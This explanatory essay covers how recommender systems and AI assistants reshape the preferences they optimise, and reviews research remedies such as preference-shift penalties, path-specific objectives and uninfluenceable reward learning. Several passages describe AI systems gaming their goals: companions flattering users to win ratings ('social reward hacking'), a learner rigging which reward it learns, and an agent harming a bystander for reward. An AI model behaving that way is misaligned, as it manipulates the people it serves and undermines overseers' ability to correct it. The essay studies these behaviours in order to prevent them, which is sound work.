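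Parents, schools, religions and friends shape everyone's meta-preferences, so outside influence alone can't discredit one. But when a system has helped to produce a person's approval, that approval is weak evidence in the system's favour, much as a reference is weak evidence if the applicant helped to write it. Approval counts for more if the person also held it before using the system, keeps it after time away, or reached it partly through people and experiences that the system didn't select.

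Alice's assistant therefore can't settle the matter by asking whether she now approves of eating fast food. If she changed her mind after her doctor told her it was safe, she has a reason that doesn't depend on the assistant, and it should order the meal. If her only reason is that the assistant has spent months telling her not to worry, there is still a strong case for following her first request, however sincerely she makes the second.

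## Should values and optimisers be treated as one system?

Alice's approval is weak evidence in favour of her assistant because the assistant helped produce it. *Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values*, a 2022 workshop paper, treats this problem as general. Some researchers study systems that optimise proxies for human values, and others study how such systems influence those values. The paper proposes a framework that treats values and optimisers as one system in which each constantly changes the other. It claims that engineers need this perspective to build AI that preserves the diversity of values across people and communities.

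Hardly anyone denies that values and optimisers affect each other. The case for treating them as one system matters only if studying each separately and then combining the results will sometimes give the wrong answer. That case rests on three claims, each of which can be true without the others: the target depends on the optimiser, the data about the target are produced under the optimiser's influence, and the optimiser has changed the people who judge its success.

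### Three claims behind the thesis

If a feed can change what a viewer enjoys, nobody can predict how well it will suit her without also predicting how it will change her. On its own, this makes the prediction harder but not impossible, and it doesn't imply harm. Even when people's values stay the same, the best recommendation can depend on what the optimiser does. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how navigation apps in 2017 sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents couldn't get out of their driveways. The best route depended on how many drivers the apps sent along it, though every driver wanted the same thing as before.

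A system can influence the data it learns from even when its target stays fixed. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation by Ensign and others in which a system sends police each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The crimes officers discover and report there train the next prediction. Because officers find more crime where they spend more time, the system keeps sending them back to the same districts, and the simulated crime figures drift away from the historical record. Ensign and colleagues corrected this measurement problem by making the system less likely to return to a district as crimes discovered there entered the data.

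An optimiser that never learns can still change the standards by which people judge it. For example, a school might never revise its wine course, but graduates would still rate the course by the standards of taste it taught them. Their ratings would therefore be a poor test of whether it was worth taking.

Each of the three problems is manageable alone because something outside it stays fixed. If the data are accurate, an analyst can model how tastes respond to a feed. If the target is fixed, a sample of choices made without recommendations will reveal it. If the optimiser isn't learning, the analyst can at least ask people about it before they use it. When all three problems occur together, a rise in satisfaction could mean that the feed has improved, that its data have become less accurate, or that its viewers have changed, and the service's own records may fit all three explanations. This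 ambiguity is the main reason for a joint analysis, which shows that the analyst needs evidence from outside the loop, such as a randomised trial, and a model for using that evidence.

### Where to draw the boundary

Dean and colleagues offer the most general way to write such a model. The AI system and each of its users have an internal state $x$, receive an input $u$ and produce an output $y$. Leaving out random disturbances,

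$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t, u_t)$$

The system's recommendations are inputs to the user, and her clicks are inputs to the system's next update. The model describes mutual shaping only if the user's $f$ depends on what the system shows her, as in Dean and colleagues' example of boredom. Creators can be modelled the same way, with a state that determines what they make. Dean and colleagues list four uses for these models: specifying an interaction precisely enough to simulate it, monitoring a deployed system, anticipating its social effects, and controlling them. They find that recommender research has focused on anticipating and controlling. Monitoring has had less attention, although it is the use that would show whether the models are right.

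Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, take the relationship between a person and an AI as their unit of analysis. They argue that a lasting relationship changes both what the user wants and how she perceives what she gets, so the goal and the feedback about it change together. They call it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues, such as flattery, to win longer conversations, more disclosure or higher ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Attachment can also make a system harder to correct. Users of AI companions have reported heartbreak after a change in the rules on sexual content, and grief after a service closed. A developer who discovers that a companion harms people may therefore find that the users it has affected most are the strongest opponents of changing it.

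Pedreschi and colleagues draw the widest boundary, around a platform with all its users and items. Widening the boundary can reverse a finding about diversity. Recommendations based on what similar customers bought may increase the variety of each person's purchases but reduce the variety across all customers, because everyone discovers the same popular products. To follow the loop, Pedreschi and colleagues want researchers to record what the system recommended, how users reacted and how the company retrained the system in each round. Companies rarely release such data. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) adds that experimenters struggle to keep treated users from interacting with the control group.

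### Alignment as control over changing preferences

*Constructive Alignment* is the most ambitious version, because Kanwal and Tran want to change what developers aim for as well as what they measure. They start from three axioms about preferences. Preferences are layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. Every layer changes. And people construct their preferences through interaction, including being asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

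If all this is true, a system that satisfies preferences also helps to generate the preferences it satisfies. Kanwal and Tran therefore define alignment as control over the path that a person's preferences take. Their model is close to the DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues, but it separates beliefs $b_t$ from preferences $\theta_t$, and the AI's action $a_t$ from the interaction structure $m_t$, meaning the way designers have it present options and ask questions:

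$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the world. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole path, subject to five constraints. It must limit conflict between her layers of preference, limit how far she would reject the path in retrospect, limit its own influence, and avoid adding factual errors to the beliefs behind her preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it must keep her options open. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, although in their model the designer sets them and the person doesn't have to hold them.

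The limit on influence shows how much depends on details. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at time $t$ between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the system and under some baseline. The constraint is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \leq B, \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{max} \ \text{ for all } t$$

Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{max}$ to limit the speed of change. But $\Delta_t$ measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far she moved in the latest step, so $\delta_{max}$ caps the size of a change, however slowly it happens. The budget $B$ also penalises lasting changes. A pupil who becomes one point fonder of mathematics and stays that way uses 12 units of the budget every year, and will eventually exceed any fixed $B$. A different baseline could avoid this, and for education Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor.

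The retrospective endorsement test has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob, once converted, would endorse his conversion. The limit on influence would have to protect him, which it can do only if someone has chosen a sensible baseline and budget. Kanwal and Tran leave open those choices, which they say require further normative commitments.

### Assistants that remember who people were

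Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. A person holds values $V$, her assistant has an estimate $M$ of those values, and present conditions favour values $E$, which change over time. Leaving out the influence of other people,

$$\dot{V} = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot{M} = \lambda(V - M)$$

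The person learns from her circumstances at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate $\lambda$. The assistant also pulls her towards that estimate with strength $\alpha$, which Tomašev and colleagues call alignment strength, although it works as influence. If $E$ moves at a steady speed $v$, her values end up trailing it by

$$\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)\frac{v}{w}$$

With the paper's default values of $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, and a drift of 0.002 per step, she trails by 0.08. Without an assistant she would trail by 0.04. If the assistant updated five times more slowly, she would trail by 0.24. These figures were calculated from the formula and aren't in the paper. The assistant has no aim of its own here, and holds her back only because it is still responding to her earlier values.

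A company that tested only the assistant would miss this, because the gap between her values and the assistant's estimate settles at $v/\lambda$ (0.02 with the default parameters) however strong the pull is. The assistant could double her lag and still estimate her values just as accurately.

The drag grows if institutions follow public opinion. If they adjust to people's average values as fast as people adjust to their circumstances, norms move half as fast as they would under outside pressures alone, and a third as fast once everyone has an assistant with the default settings.

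Tomašev and colleagues also warn that populations could converge on a single set of values that suits few of their subgroups. Their theorem is weaker evidence against AI than it may seem. It assumes a static environment, where every assistant catches up with its user and $\alpha$ drops out, so the convergence comes entirely from social influence. In an extension where developers give every assistant the same principles, the assistants do add a centralising pull.

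The model also assumes that $E$ is the right place to be. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if conditions began to reward eroding human rights, assistants that held people to their older values might protect those rights.

| Version | Unit of analysis | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | An AI system and its individual users, each with an internal state | How each state responds to the other's output |
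| Kirk and colleagues | A relationship between a person and an AI | Psychological and behavioural effects of real, sustained use |
| Kanwal and Tran | The path of one person's preferences and beliefs | Distance from a baseline, inner conflict, later regret, factual error |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A population of people with personal assistants | The gap between people's values and those their conditions favour, and recovery after a shock |
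| Pedreschi and colleagues | A platform with its users and items | Outcomes such as diversity, at each retraining |

### Are values stable enough to treat as fixed?

Engineers often treat a slowly changing quantity as constant, and values look like a good candidate for this. Seven weeks of a ranked feed did not change party identification, and the shift in value priorities after a conversation with a chatbot faded within minutes. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the lag shrinks in proportion to the speed of drift and disappears when conditions don't change. A critic could fairly say that modelling values as changing adds a dozen parameters nobody can estimate and makes only a tiny correction. Kanwal and Tran concede part of this by accepting simpler models for systems whose influence is limited and temporary.

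Whether the correction is tiny depends on the length of the study. In the example of happiness and beauty, the person came to see the proxy's end state as a gain once her weight on happiness passed about 1.41. If that weight rose from 1 by 0.01 a month, treating her values as fixed would work very well for a one-year study. After about three and a half years, she would see the end state as a gain, but an assessment based on her original values would still count it as a loss.

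So the objection holds for a spelling corrector, and probably for most single conversations. But existing trials are too short to justify either assumption for a service that people use for ten years.

### New tastes or new knowledge?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that their profession should explain behaviour without appealing to changes in taste. For example, someone who listens to more and more music may always have wanted musical enjoyment. Her past listening has made her a more skilled listener, so she now gets more enjoyment from each hour of music.

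The viewer of feud clips fits this account well. Suppose an hour of recipes always gives her 3 units of enjoyment, while an hour of feuds gives her 2 when the people in them are strangers and 4 once she knows their history. She switches to feuds as she learns that history, although she values each unit of enjoyment as much as before. If every apparent change of taste worked like this, one standard would apply throughout her life, and nobody would have to choose between serving her earlier self and her later one.

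The feed still changes what the viewer knows, so the best clip for her depends on what it showed her earlier. The company also still trains on clicks that its own choices made more likely. Stigler and Becker's argument removes only the problem that the values viewers judge by might change. If they are right, a company needs a joint analysis to predict what viewers will do, but not to decide whether those viewers are better off.

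It is hard to show that they are right, because an economist can posit an unobserved skill behind almost any change. Beliefs are easier to test. Kanwal and Tran report from earlier research that students' educational preferences rested partly on mistaken folk theories, and changed when the students learned that the theories were wrong. If correcting a false belief removes a new want, the want depended on the belief. But if someone who used to find cruelty repellent now enjoys it, and correcting her beliefs doesn't change that, it is implausible that she has merely acquired a skill.

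### Hayek's answer to Galbraith

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers in rich countries increasingly create the wants they satisfy, partly through advertising. He called this the dependence effect, and concluded that satisfying such wants couldn't justify the production that created them. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex from others. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but it doesn't follow that literature is unimportant. If we counted every outside influence on values as a defect, we would have to condemn schools, friendships and most of culture.

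Hayek was right that a want's origin doesn't make it worthless, and a joint analysis is consistent with this. From Galbraith's argument, it needs only the claim that satisfying a want you created is weak evidence that you served people well. That claim also applies to Alice's assistant.

Hayek's defence also relied on competition. Each producer was one influence among many on a consumer who could choose between them, so none could determine what she wanted. Pedreschi and colleagues grant that librarians, friends and television advertisements have always influenced choices, but argue that AI-based recommenders magnify the pervasiveness, persuasiveness, traceability, speed and complexity of that influence. Traceability probably matters most. An advertiser in 1961 saw sales figures, whereas a recommender logs what it showed each person and what she did next, and can adjust to her by the following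 day. But other apps, friends and schools still compete for her attention, and the small effects in field trials suggest that no feed comes close to determining what people want.

### The danger of a theory of control

A company that can predict how a person's preferences will respond to each action has much of what it needs to manipulate them. Kanwal and Tran call for models that make such predictions, and for algorithms that plan actions and interaction structure together. They say intervention may be necessary where existing preferences encode harm, such as discrimination or addiction. Their equations treat the person as a state to regulate, within limits that somebody else chooses. A government could use the same reasoning and equations to correct its critics' values.

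Kanwal and Tran can answer that influence happens whether or not anyone models it. Their constraints apply to the system, not the person, and outsiders can dispute a limit that is written down. This is a good argument for measuring influence, but it is less helpful in deciding who should set the limits, because a company could publish a baseline and budget that it chose to suit itself.

Dean and colleagues' list of uses suggests a partial answer to the objection. An auditor can use a model of changing preferences to monitor a service and anticipate its effects, without the service's own optimiser using that model to plan. The objection is therefore much stronger against control than against joint analysis, though a model built for auditors would also be useful to a manipulator who obtained it.

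### When the joint analysis changes the answer

Analysing values and the optimiser separately is enough when the optimiser barely affects people's values over the period in question. It can also be enough when the effect is large, as long as people's changed responses are not used to train the optimiser or judge its success. For the drivers in Leonia, a traffic model would be enough, because the apps changed the drivers' routes but not their aims.

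Even when a change in values feeds back to the optimiser, the best choice may stay the same. Suppose that in January a viewer would score a feed of recipes at 6 and a feed of feuds at 5. The service then shows her feuds for a year. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes.

| Effect of the year on the viewer | Recipes in December | Feuds in December | Better feed by her December scores |
|---|---|---|---|
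| None | 6 | 5 | Recipes |
| She is easier to please | 8 | 7 | Recipes |
| Her taste has changed | 4 | 8 | Feuds |

If she has only become easier to please, the company's satisfaction figures will make the feud feed look better than it is, but an analyst who compares the two feeds will still recommend recipes. If her taste has changed, an analyst who studies her in January and one who studies her in December will recommend opposite feeds, and each will be right about her taste at the time. To judge whether the year served her well, either analyst would have to compare it with the year of recipes she didn't have. The company, for its part, retrains its model on her December clicks. The model may reach performative stability and predict viewers like her very accurately, and it will then offer feuds to the next person who is only mildly curious about them.

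## What can keep optimisation from distorting values?

In the loop that turns a mildly curious viewer into a lover of feuds, the feed changes what she enjoys, and her changed behaviour then trains the feed. A company would have to cut one of these two links to break the loop. Most proposed remedies only weaken a link, and some leave both in place and give the optimiser a new proxy. A remedy that stopped the feed from ever changing her taste would go too far, because the feed could then never introduce her to anything new.

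### Penalising predicted shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone uses it. A company trains a model on its logs of what it offered each user and what she picked. The model infers her preferences at each step, using an assumed rule for how people choose. The company then simulates her using the new recommender. The recommender offers a list, the model picks an item as she probably would, and the pick joins her history before the next list. Many such runs give a forecast of her preferences under the new recommender.

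The company needs a baseline to compare with the forecast. One option is her initial preferences, which a second model can estimate from her later choices. Another is a forecast of what she would prefer if the recommender showed items at random, which Carroll and colleagues treat as an approximation to having no recommender.

The penalty is the difference between how much she likes her chosen items under the new recommender and how much she would have liked the same items with her baseline preferences. With the weights in their simulation, subtracting the penalties amounts to scoring every chosen item $x_t$ three times:

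$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{rnd}\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is her preference under the new recommender, $u_0$ is her initial preference, and $u_t^{rnd}$ is the preference she would have after random recommendations. Each product is positive if she would like the item with that preference and negative if she would dislike it.

The table gives the totals when the researchers trained and evaluated recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users change.

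| Recommender | Score by induced preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender satisfied the preferences it had produced in users but gave them nothing of value by their initial preferences. The penalty raised the score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted recommender without a penalty.

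The last row also shows a drawback. The penalised recommender's choices suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones. This is a mild form of the reward lock-in that held Bob to his old beliefs.

The simulated users make the problem easier to see than in reality. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and all users start with similar tastes. They must pick something from every list. They expect future lists to resemble the current one, and their tastes tend to shift towards what such lists would satisfy. The researchers also made users more predictable in two regions of the circle, and most predictable in the region furthest from where they began. A far-sighted recommender could therefore gain by moving users there. The experiment shows that the penalty can remove a harmful incentive that the researchers built in, but it doesn't measure how strong such incentives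 are on a real service.

A company would also lack full knowledge of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender on the learned model instead, it still scored 5.61 by initial preferences. The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It ranked the policies correctly but scored the unpenalised far-sighted recommender at 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08. It was also trained on unusually helpful logs, half of them from a recommender that offered the whole catalogue evenly most of the time. A real company may have few records of what people choose when nobody is steering them.

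The penalty slows the first link but does not affect the second. It also penalises changes that people welcome. In an invented example, a pupil who has come to love mathematics scores a mathematics video at 0.8, while his initial self and his self under random recommendations both score it at −0.2, for a total of 0.4. A football video that all three versions score at 0.3 totals 0.9, so the service shows him football. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because no list of safe changes is complete.

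### Removing the reward for influence

A penalty discourages influence, but an optimiser will still exert it if the gain is larger than the penalty. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the gain. They call part of the world, such as a person's preferences, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be like and deliberate action could easily damage it. Training under a path-specific objective counts an action's effects on reward, except those that pass through the delicate part.

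In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a man is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the agent's training scores every plan as though the man were still on the path. Pushing him in then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

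The same calculation works for a video feed. Suppose a viewer watches recipes for five minutes and feuds for two, but a week of feuds would raise the two minutes to eight. Ordinary long-run training would count eight minutes for feuds. Path-specific training still counts two, because that is how long she would watch them if the feed hadn't influenced her, so the feed learns to show her recipes.

If the man falls into the river by himself, the agent takes the short way. This flexibility is useful because a feed should respond when a viewer's friends get her interested in feuds. But the agent also takes the short way if it has pushed him in by accident. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a one in ten chance of acting at random at each step, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, partly because of such accidents. A feed with this objective could likewise change a viewer's taste as a side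 effect and then serve the new taste.

The method therefore keeps people safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to harm them, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested the method in a simulated news service that Krueger and his co-authors had built, changing only the scores that determined which recommenders the training procedure copied. Users' preferences drifted less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because the simulation's rules made it inevitable. Even random recommendations changed the simulated users' preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics.

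Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already hear from many sides. They add that this stability could fail if the content someone currently finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. A feed would then radicalise people even without an incentive to do so.

Designers can't identify a path-specific effect beyond a single step from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions about how people change. They must also decide what counts as delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected preferences but not loyalty, because they assumed that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Their model would not distinguish loyalty from a compulsive habit of opening the app.

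Path-specific training doesn't hold anyone's preferences in place, so it blocks fewer welcome changes than a penalty does. But it gives a tutor no credit for the enjoyment he creates. A pupil who would have disliked algebra without the tutor may now look forward to it, but the objective still scores next month's algebra as something the pupil dislikes.

### Learning values without steering the answer

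Some systems learn what to aim for while they are acting. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such a system to a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother, even if asking her loses the child a point whichever career the child ends up with, since 9 is still more than 1.

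Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, because the learner's actions affect which goal it can expect to learn. But ruling out rigging isn't enough. Suppose a chess program will play white and want white to win if a coin lands heads, and will play black and want black to win if it lands tails. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals but not the sides, so that it wants its opponent to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable by their definition. The program still does better by swapping, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

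They therefore recommend an uninfluenceable process, in which the goal depends only on facts that the learner can't change. Suppose someone tells an agent to pursue whatever goal is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the note would have said had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note won't change the agent's goal.

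An experiment in a small grid world compared an ordinary learner with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoided asking either parent and went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own uncertain standard but −0.1 by the correct one. The other learner went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

This gives a good answer for Alice and her diet. Her assistant would ask what she would want now if she had never used it, so it would take into account her doctor's all-clear but not the effect of its own soothing.

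The rule works less well if the assistant has taught Alice something true, such as that she had misread her test results. The Alice who never used the assistant would still be following a needlessly strict diet, and the assistant would have to enforce that diet. Armstrong and colleagues also note that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers must therefore settle in advance what counts as asking and whose answer counts, and they give up much of their ability to correct a mistake later.

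If a company could estimate the counterfactual answers accurately, the changes the system causes in people would no longer alter the system's goal. That would break the second link, but the system could still change people as a side effect.

### Setting a limit

Kanwal and Tran limit how far a person's preferences may be from a baseline, and no gain in engagement can justify exceeding that limit. They suggest measuring the distance by what people would choose in a fixed situation, because preferences can't be observed directly. For example, a company could show the same test menu to people on the new feed and people on the baseline feed. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second pick a feud clip, the distance is 15 percentage points.

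That gap is an average, so it can miss influence that pushes people in opposite directions. If the new feed makes half its viewers love feuds and the other half hate them, its viewers may still pick feuds as often overall as viewers of the other feed. The formula has the same weakness because it compares expected preferences. A system with an even chance of pushing someone's taste one point up or one point down leaves the expected taste unchanged. Nobody can observe one person under both feeds, so a limit for each individual has to rely on a model's estimate of how that person would otherwise have developed.

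Measurement can also disturb the result. Kanwal and Tran point out that people's answers depend on whether they are choosing, rating or pricing the options. Regular testing would also have a small influence.

A strict limit slows all drift, including changes people want. An app that helps people stop gambling succeeds by moving them far from where they would otherwise be, so it would need a looser limit or a different baseline, such as the effect of a human counsellor. The company that runs the app shouldn't grant this exception itself.

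### Asking people instead of watching them

Companies can also keep the same optimiser but change what it optimises. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that ask randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. Thousands of people answer each day. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that they answer on a five-point scale. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences in who responds, then uses them to train a model that predicts interest.

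The surveys showed that Meta's earlier rules for identifying interests had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half of the matches they identified were wrong. Lakhani (2026), in *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*, reports that precision has since risen to 63.2%, while Social Media Today reports more than 70%.

Meta's survey is a better proxy, but it leaves the feedback loop between proxy and values in place. It would do little about preference drift, because a viewer who has come to love feuds will truthfully say so. PPC Land reports that Meta also counts better retention among the benefits, so the survey still helps to optimise a measure of use.

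Asking people what they want from a feed as a whole could get closer to their values. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. Feeds based on their stated preferences differed from the engagement-based feed even more than a random ordering did. These feeds offered about as much news from across the political spectrum as the engagement-based feed, whereas the Twitter audit had found that ranking by stated preferences removed many posts from the other political side. The difference may be due to independents, who made up 30% of the people interviewed.

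How researchers ask people what they want also seems to matter. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview and others completed a structured form. People preferred the interview-based feed to a baseline feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. For the form, the figures were 33% and 28%, a difference that could easily be chance. The tests didn't compare the two methods with each other, so the advantage of interviews is less certain than these percentages suggest.

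*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) bases ranking directly on users' values. Participants completed a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, and the researchers used the answers to rerank posts from each person's Twitter timeline. Participants then saw the top twenty posts from this reranking beside the top twenty from Twitter's engagement ranking.

A service using this method would have to decide how often to repeat the questionnaire. If it never did, someone who became less interested in status at forty would still get a feed based on her answers at twenty-five. If it repeated the questionnaire every month, any change the feed had caused in her values would affect the next ranking. Posts would change too, because writers would learn which phrases count as signs of kindness or independence in the ranking.

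Asking people later whether they are satisfied catches regret better than asking them immediately. A viewer may rate a clip highly at midnight and wish the next morning that she had slept. But after a long delay, the people who disliked the service most may have left, so the survey misses them. Suppose 100 people join and 40 leave within three months. If 48 of the remaining 60 are glad they joined, the company reports 80% satisfaction. If only 5 of the 40 who left would say the same, the true figure for all 100 is 53%. A delay also doesn't correct for people who now approve because the service changed them.

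### Ranking across divides

Another signal favours posts that people in opposing groups value. Suppose 95% of one party and 15% of the other approve of post A, while half of each party approves of post B. If the parties are the same size, A has the higher average approval, at 55% against 50%. Ranking by approval in the less favourable party puts B first, at 50% against 15%. In the field trial by Stray and colleagues, one of the five alternative rankings used a similar principle, and polarisation fell slightly across the five.

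Extreme posts can also mislead readers about what other people think. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports a field experiment on Bluesky, a social network whose open design let researchers control the ranking without the company's help. Their "diversified extremity" algorithm made users' beliefs about social norms more accurate, and users enjoyed the platform as much as before. Someone who wrongly thinks everyone else is furious may learn to be furious too, so a ranking that corrects this belief removes one way the loop changes people's values, without deciding what those values should be.

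Cross-party approval is still a proxy. Writers can learn to produce bland posts that nobody minds, and both sides can approve of something false. Ranking posts by cross-party approval may also slow moral change that people later welcome, since new moral claims often begin with a minority and offend nearly everyone else. A platform that ranked posts this way in 1900 would probably have shown few people the arguments for votes for women.

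### Control by users

Buttons let people tell an algorithm that they object to a particular recommendation. In October 2025, Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* reported that Facebook was adding a "Not Interested" button to Reels. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, users can also hide or save a reel to influence what they see next. To find reels that Meta hasn't personalised, they have to use the search feature in a separate tab. They therefore need to know what to search for, which is much more work than scrolling.

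*The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that gives users finer control, letting them rerank their feeds in real time by 78 qualities, such as wisdom and usefulness. A person could use it to act on a meta-preference, such as turning up wisdom because she wants to care about it more. This is an advantage over penalties and limits, which can't distinguish the changes she seeks from those that happen to her. But the weak result for structured forms suggests that many people would struggle to translate what they want into 78 settings, and many may never open the settings at all.

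Letting users choose among competing algorithms means they can leave one without having to design another. It also creates a new selection process. If developers earn money according to how many people use their algorithm, the algorithms people keep choosing will survive, and an algorithm can keep its users by cultivating a taste that only it satisfies. Choice works best when people can try an alternative for a few weeks, easily switch back, and see what each algorithm optimises before they decide.

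### Audits and holdout groups

Outsiders can look for changes that users don't notice, but platforms can afford this work more easily than universities. Stray and colleagues estimate that recruiting and paying participants to test one ranking for four months costs about $50,000. At that rate, testing ten versions of a feed would cost about $500,000, excluding researchers' pay, and a large platform may try far more than ten versions in that time.

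Platforms could do this more cheaply with long-term holdout groups, which keep some users off the new feed. These users provide a baseline of real people, which the penalty and the limit both lack, although friends on the new feed may still influence them. Researchers could give both groups the same test menu every few months and check whether the learned model had predicted the difference between their choices.

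A company could go further and train its recommender only on the choices of people whose feeds don't adapt to them. This would remove most of the second link, because the recommender would no longer learn from tastes that the main feed had created. But the service would be worse. The recommender would have less data, would adapt more slowly to new interests, and couldn't learn from a pupil who had worked through the easy puzzles and wanted harder ones. The main feed would also keep changing people.

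Audits are open to the problem Campbell described. If regulators judge a platform by one published score, such as how warmly users feel towards the other political party, the platform has a reason to raise that score in whatever way is easiest. It could remove politics from the feed in the week before the survey. Auditors can make this harder by varying the questions and dates, and by keeping some measures secret until the results are in.
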